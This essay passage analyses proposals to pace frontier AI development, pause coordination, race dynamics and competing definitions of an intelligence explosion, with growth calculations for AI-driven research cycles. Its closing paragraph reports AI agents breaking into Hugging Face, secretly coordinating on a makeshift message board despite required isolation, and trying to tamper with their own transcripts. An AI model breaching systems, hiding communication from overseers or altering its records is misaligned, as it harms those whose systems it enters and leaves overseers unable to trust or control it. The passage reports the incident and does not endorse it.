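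In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added principles for legislation, which Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under these principles, regulators could overrule a company by blocking training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and could stop models that crossed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

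One of his proposals would directly restrict the design cycle. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. If the rule applied to every generation, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait four. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor. But a developer might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as "much more capable".

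Other proposals might not cover the design cycle. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement until it is safe. People take part in the design cycle, so a ban on full autonomy could fail to apply to it, even if those people approved everything the oracle proposed.

OpenAI published its own plan for shared thresholds within hours of Amodei's second essay. The plan would measure ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The plan also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, a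 serious gap in a rule meant to restrain competitors.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic compares this with arms control but considers it harder in one respect, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

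The offer has so many conditions that it commits Anthropic to little until somebody builds a way to verify a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the call came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. The timing is a fair reason to suspect the company's motives, but it doesn't make the conditions wrong, and a pause without verification would reward whoever cheated.

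### Losing the lead to someone less careful

The usual argument against slowing down is that less careful developers will catch up. Anthropic accepts that this could leave everyone less safe, and says that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants chip export controls alongside any domestic rules, which would help preserve the lead that slower development reduces.

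This argument is weak against a single short pause but much stronger against repeated or open-ended ones. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A single six-week delay is shorter than most of those gaps. But a company that took six extra weeks in every generation would use up a six-month lead in about four generations if its rivals never slowed down.

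Each developer can also justify continuing by believing that its own successor AI would be safer than a rival's. Suppose each of two developers believes that its own successor has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the other's has a 10% chance. Each concludes that the world is safer if it builds its successor first, so both continue, though at least one of them is wrong about the risks.

The argument also assumes that rivals will go just as fast whatever the holder does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi disputes this, arguing that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence leads others to race. If so, slowing down might also slow the rivals, and the holder would lose less of its lead than it feared. The events of 2026 don't settle the point. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September essay, but OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position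 and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of Amodei's proposals question whether tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. In the race model, fewer competitors usually means less risk, so a rule that kept newcomers out might make the cycle safer while leaving a few companies to decide how far it goes. Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies and give regulators power over their training. This answers part of the objection, provided the regulators don't depend on those companies to tell them what is safe.

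## Whether this is an intelligence explosion

Much of the argument about pauses and limits comes from fear of an intelligence explosion. The phrase can mean any of four things: that the AI supplies most of the improvement, that growth accelerates, that ability ends up far above human level, or that events move too fast for people to respond. A design cycle can meet some of these conditions but not others, so people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is an explosion.

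### Four meanings of the phrase

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI becomes the main source of its own progress. *Superintelligence 6* quotes his book as saying that improvement after this point is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by the work of others.

Crossover implies little about how fast intelligence grows. In Benthall's simple version of Bostrom's equation, the AI contributes effort aI and outside researchers contribute b, so crossover comes when intelligence, I, equals b/a. If a is 0.1, b is 10 and recalcitrance stays at 1, crossover comes at an intelligence of 100, when growth is 20% a year. At an intelligence of 1,000, the AI supplies ten elevenths of the effort, but growth has fallen to 11% because the researchers' fixed contribution is now small relative to intelligence. The researchers can also postpone crossover by hiring, since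 doubling b doubles the intelligence at which crossover comes.

People who define an intelligence explosion by acceleration disagree about how much it takes. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts defined it as a feedback loop in which AI takes over most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of the machine-learning researchers who responded thought this at least 50% likely. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase only for ability that becomes infinite in finite time.

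The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that infinite growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which is still possible even if people add a fixed delay to each generation.

Good's 1965 argument ended with machines leaving human intelligence far behind, which could happen quickly or slowly. Even at a constant improvement rate of 10% a year, an oracle would be nearly 14,000 times as able after a century. Growth could also accelerate for a while but stop below the human level, or take the AI far above that level in only a few subjects.

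The remaining meaning concerns people as much as AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes an explosion that transforms civilisation "faster than humanity can understand or control". How fast that is may vary by field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) compares viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI.

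### Whether an oracle's answer counts as its own contribution

Bostrom's definition of crossover, taken literally, is a poor guide to where the improvement comes from. Under that reading an oracle never reaches crossover, because its only actions are answers and people do everything that turns an answer into a successor. This would be true even if the oracle had designed every detail and the staff had typed in its code without reading it.

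An answer counts as the oracle's contribution to the extent that the successor would have turned out the same whoever carried out the work. Similarly, people usually credit an architect with a building because the builders follow the plans and would have built something else from different plans. Copying and typing don't reduce the oracle's share, but choosing the aim, rejecting a design or noticing an error does. A holder who rejects nine designs and rewrites half of the tenth contributes much more than a builder does.

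Whether the system has passed crossover also depends on what "the system" includes. If it includes the oracle's staff, outsiders supply little except chips, electricity and data, but by the same standard many software companies passed crossover long before they had any AI. Counting only the oracle is more useful, because crossover can then distinguish growth driven by AI from growth driven by a good team.

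### Removing the AI, then the people

One way to compare the two contributions is to imagine removing the AI for the next few generations, then putting it back and removing the people:

loss without the AI = 1 − (progress of people alone / progress of both)

loss without people = 1 − (progress of AI alone / progress of both)

The two losses needn't add up to 100%. If progress requires both, each is 100%.

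At Anthropic today, removing the people would almost certainly slow research more than removing the AI would. If AI makes the staff 1.55 times as productive, as Redwood Research estimates, removing the AI would reduce their output by about 35%. If the staff's own estimate of four times is right, their output would fall by 75%. Progress would fall by less than output, because it also depends on chips. Without people, nearly all the work would eventually stop. By Anthropic's own index, AI does none of the company's research and development without human involvement.

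The test has to be changed for an oracle, because even a brilliant one makes no progress if nobody carries out its answers. A fairer comparison replaces the staff with a program like the one Tallinn imagined, which asks the same question every time, then builds and adopts whatever design comes back. If progress hardly changes, the staff were supplying only labour, but if the program soon wastes its chips on bad designs, they were supplying judgement too. Progress might even speed up, because the program would avoid the delays people cause. The staff would still be useful in that case, since much of their work is for safety, which the test doesn't measure.

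A sceptic can object that people have always used tools to make better tools. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if recursive self-improvement only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, it describes almost every technology in history. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Without that software, engineers would make almost no progress on designing a modern chip, so the removal test alone can't distinguish the chip industry from a design cycle.

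They reply that AI contributes far more to the next generation than earlier tools did. Chip-design software carries out work that engineers have specified, and people come up with most of the ideas for the next chip. In a design cycle, the AI increasingly supplies the design too, so each advance speeds up a larger share of the work. By Amdahl's law, a tool that does a fifth of the work can make the whole job at most 1.25 times as fast, while one that does nine tenths can make it up to ten times as fast. This is a good reply, but it makes the difference a matter of degree, so there may be no clear moment when ordinary toolmaking becomes an explosion.

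### Yudkowsky, Drexler and Hanson

Yudkowsky attributes the explosion to an optimiser that improves its own optimising process. People have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could improve its own methods of thinking would use each improvement to find the next. A design cycle only partly meets this standard, because it improves the oracle but not the staff.

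Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes recursive improvement in AI technology as a whole, without any agent that rewrites its own code. AI research consists of many separate tasks, and developers can automate them one at a time with different systems. Better systems then speed up the next round of research, while people direct the overall process.

Of the three positions, Drexler's is closest to the design cycle. It also resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI do now, where staff set the aims and many AI agents carry out the tasks. His account shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a self-rewriting program, but it gives less reason to expect people to keep directing the process. A holder who wants more accurate answers has good reasons to let the AI run its own trials.

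The economist Robin Hanson expects improvement to be spread across many firms and tools. In a 2008 debate, he and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary start-up called UberTool, whose costs would fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. Hanson later reviewed *Superintelligence* and, according to *Superintelligence 6*, again found it implausible that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

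Hanson's view allows for very fast growth, but not for one holder getting far ahead of everyone else. The holder buys chips, data and software from other firms, and sells answers that may help its rivals. Recent experience fits this fairly well, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But a lead of a few months would matter much more if progress sped up. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a company three months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress were ten times as fast and the gap were still three months, the leader's software would be about a hundred times as efficient. Whether Hanson is right would then depend on how quickly rivals could copy the leader, and the present pace offers little evidence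 about that.

### Software, chip design and chip production

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought distinguished three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. An oracle could contribute to each.

| Loop | What the oracle supplies | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, code | Train the successor and test it |
| Chip technology | Designs for better chips | Test the designs and adapt the factories |
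| Chip production | Plans for more factories, and for robots to work in them | Build the factories, and supply them with power and materials |

Chan and colleagues focus on the software loop because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An oracle's holder loses some of that advantage by spending weeks on approval, but the software loop is still by far the quickest of the three.

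The hardware loops could relieve a shortage of chips that had stopped the software loop. They also affect the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. One company can run the software loop in its own data centres, but making advanced chips requires suppliers in many countries, so an explosion that depended on chip production would look more like the broad growth Hanson expects.

### Three cases

The table applies the four meanings to an oracle that its holder consults once, a cycle in which people approve every generation, and a laboratory with no people.

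| | Oracle consulted once | Cycle with human approval | Fully automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI supplies most of the improvement | For one design at most | Yes, if the staff add little except labour | Yes, apart from chips and power |
| Growth accelerates | No | Possible | Possible |
| Ability ends far above the human level | Only if the first oracle was close to it | Possible | Possible |
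| Events outrun people's response | Possible, through one dangerous answer | Less likely for the holder than for everyone else | Likely if growth accelerates |

A single consultation can produce a large jump in capability, but improvement can't accelerate without a second round. One consultation could still overwhelm people if whoever controls the AI asked it for a weapon instead of a better question-answering AI.

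The 4.5-month doubling time gives a rough idea of how much the cycle with human approval could accelerate progress. At that rate, efficiency doubles about 2.7 times a year, so progress ten times as fast would require about 27 doublings a year. If approval and other human steps take 60 days and everything else is instant, the holder gets through six generations a year. If each generation doubles efficiency, progress is 2.3 times as fast as now. For progress to be ten times as fast, each successor would have to be about 21 times as efficient as the one before, or about 440 times if training and experiments take another 60 days.

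A cycle in which people approve every generation can speed up, but for it to speed up tenfold, each generation would have to be an enormous improvement on the last, and reviewers would find those designs hardest to judge. Whoever holds the AI could let it make many small improvements between approvals, but then people would no longer be approving every generation.

People outside the company don't have the reviewers' power to refuse to go faster. If a legislature needed two years to pass a law, the company would produce 12 generations of the AI in that time.

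Chen and colleagues classify such arrangements by who checks the improvements. People are "in the loop" if they review each change, and "on the loop" if an automatic signal picks the improvements while they audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements. By this classification, a holder who approves only every fifth generation has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

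They also distinguish improvement against a fixed outside standard from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. The company with a private set of hard questions is doing the first kind. It can replace its oracle many times without letting any oracle determine what counts as "better". An automated laboratory would lose that protection if it started writing its own tests.

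Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues note that some people treat it as sufficient. If returns to research are low, a fully automated laboratory could still slow down.

### Where the September 2026 paper puts the threshold

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

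The definition leaves the amount of acceleration open. Two years of progress in six months is a fourfold speed-up, while five years in one month is a sixtyfold one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise definition is tricky and leave it for future work.

Their main calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else runs short. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

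4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That result depends heavily on returns to research being well above 1. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and λ at 1, reaching ten times the pace would take more than seven years and about 51 doublings of efficiency, or a roughly two quadrillionfold increase. Software may well reach its limits before that. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

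Chan and colleagues also estimate how many researchers an automated company would gain. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would provide 20 million working days of research every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. For comparison, frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

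Chan and colleagues illustrate how much such a workforce might matter by asking readers to imagine a tenth as many researchers as today, or researchers working a tenth as fast, which would probably slow progress dramatically. That is likely true, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up as much. In the earlier formula for research effort, with fixed chips and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenth of the thinking divides the speed of research by 5.5, while ten times the thinking multiplies it by only 1.8. Chan and colleagues themselves call the evidence on computing power mixed.

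Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from current systems haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the feedback loop (9% a point, against a threshold of 15%). The gap is much wider if Redwood Research is right about productivity at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It isn't enough, because progress could cross the threshold and speed up only slightly, or soon hit a bottleneck.

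There is better evidence that AI is taking on longer tasks, and some tentative extrapolations suggest that it will automate months-long research projects around mid-2028. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

People can lose track of an AI long before any such threshold. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them had set up a makeshift message board. They later tried to tamper with their own transcripts.
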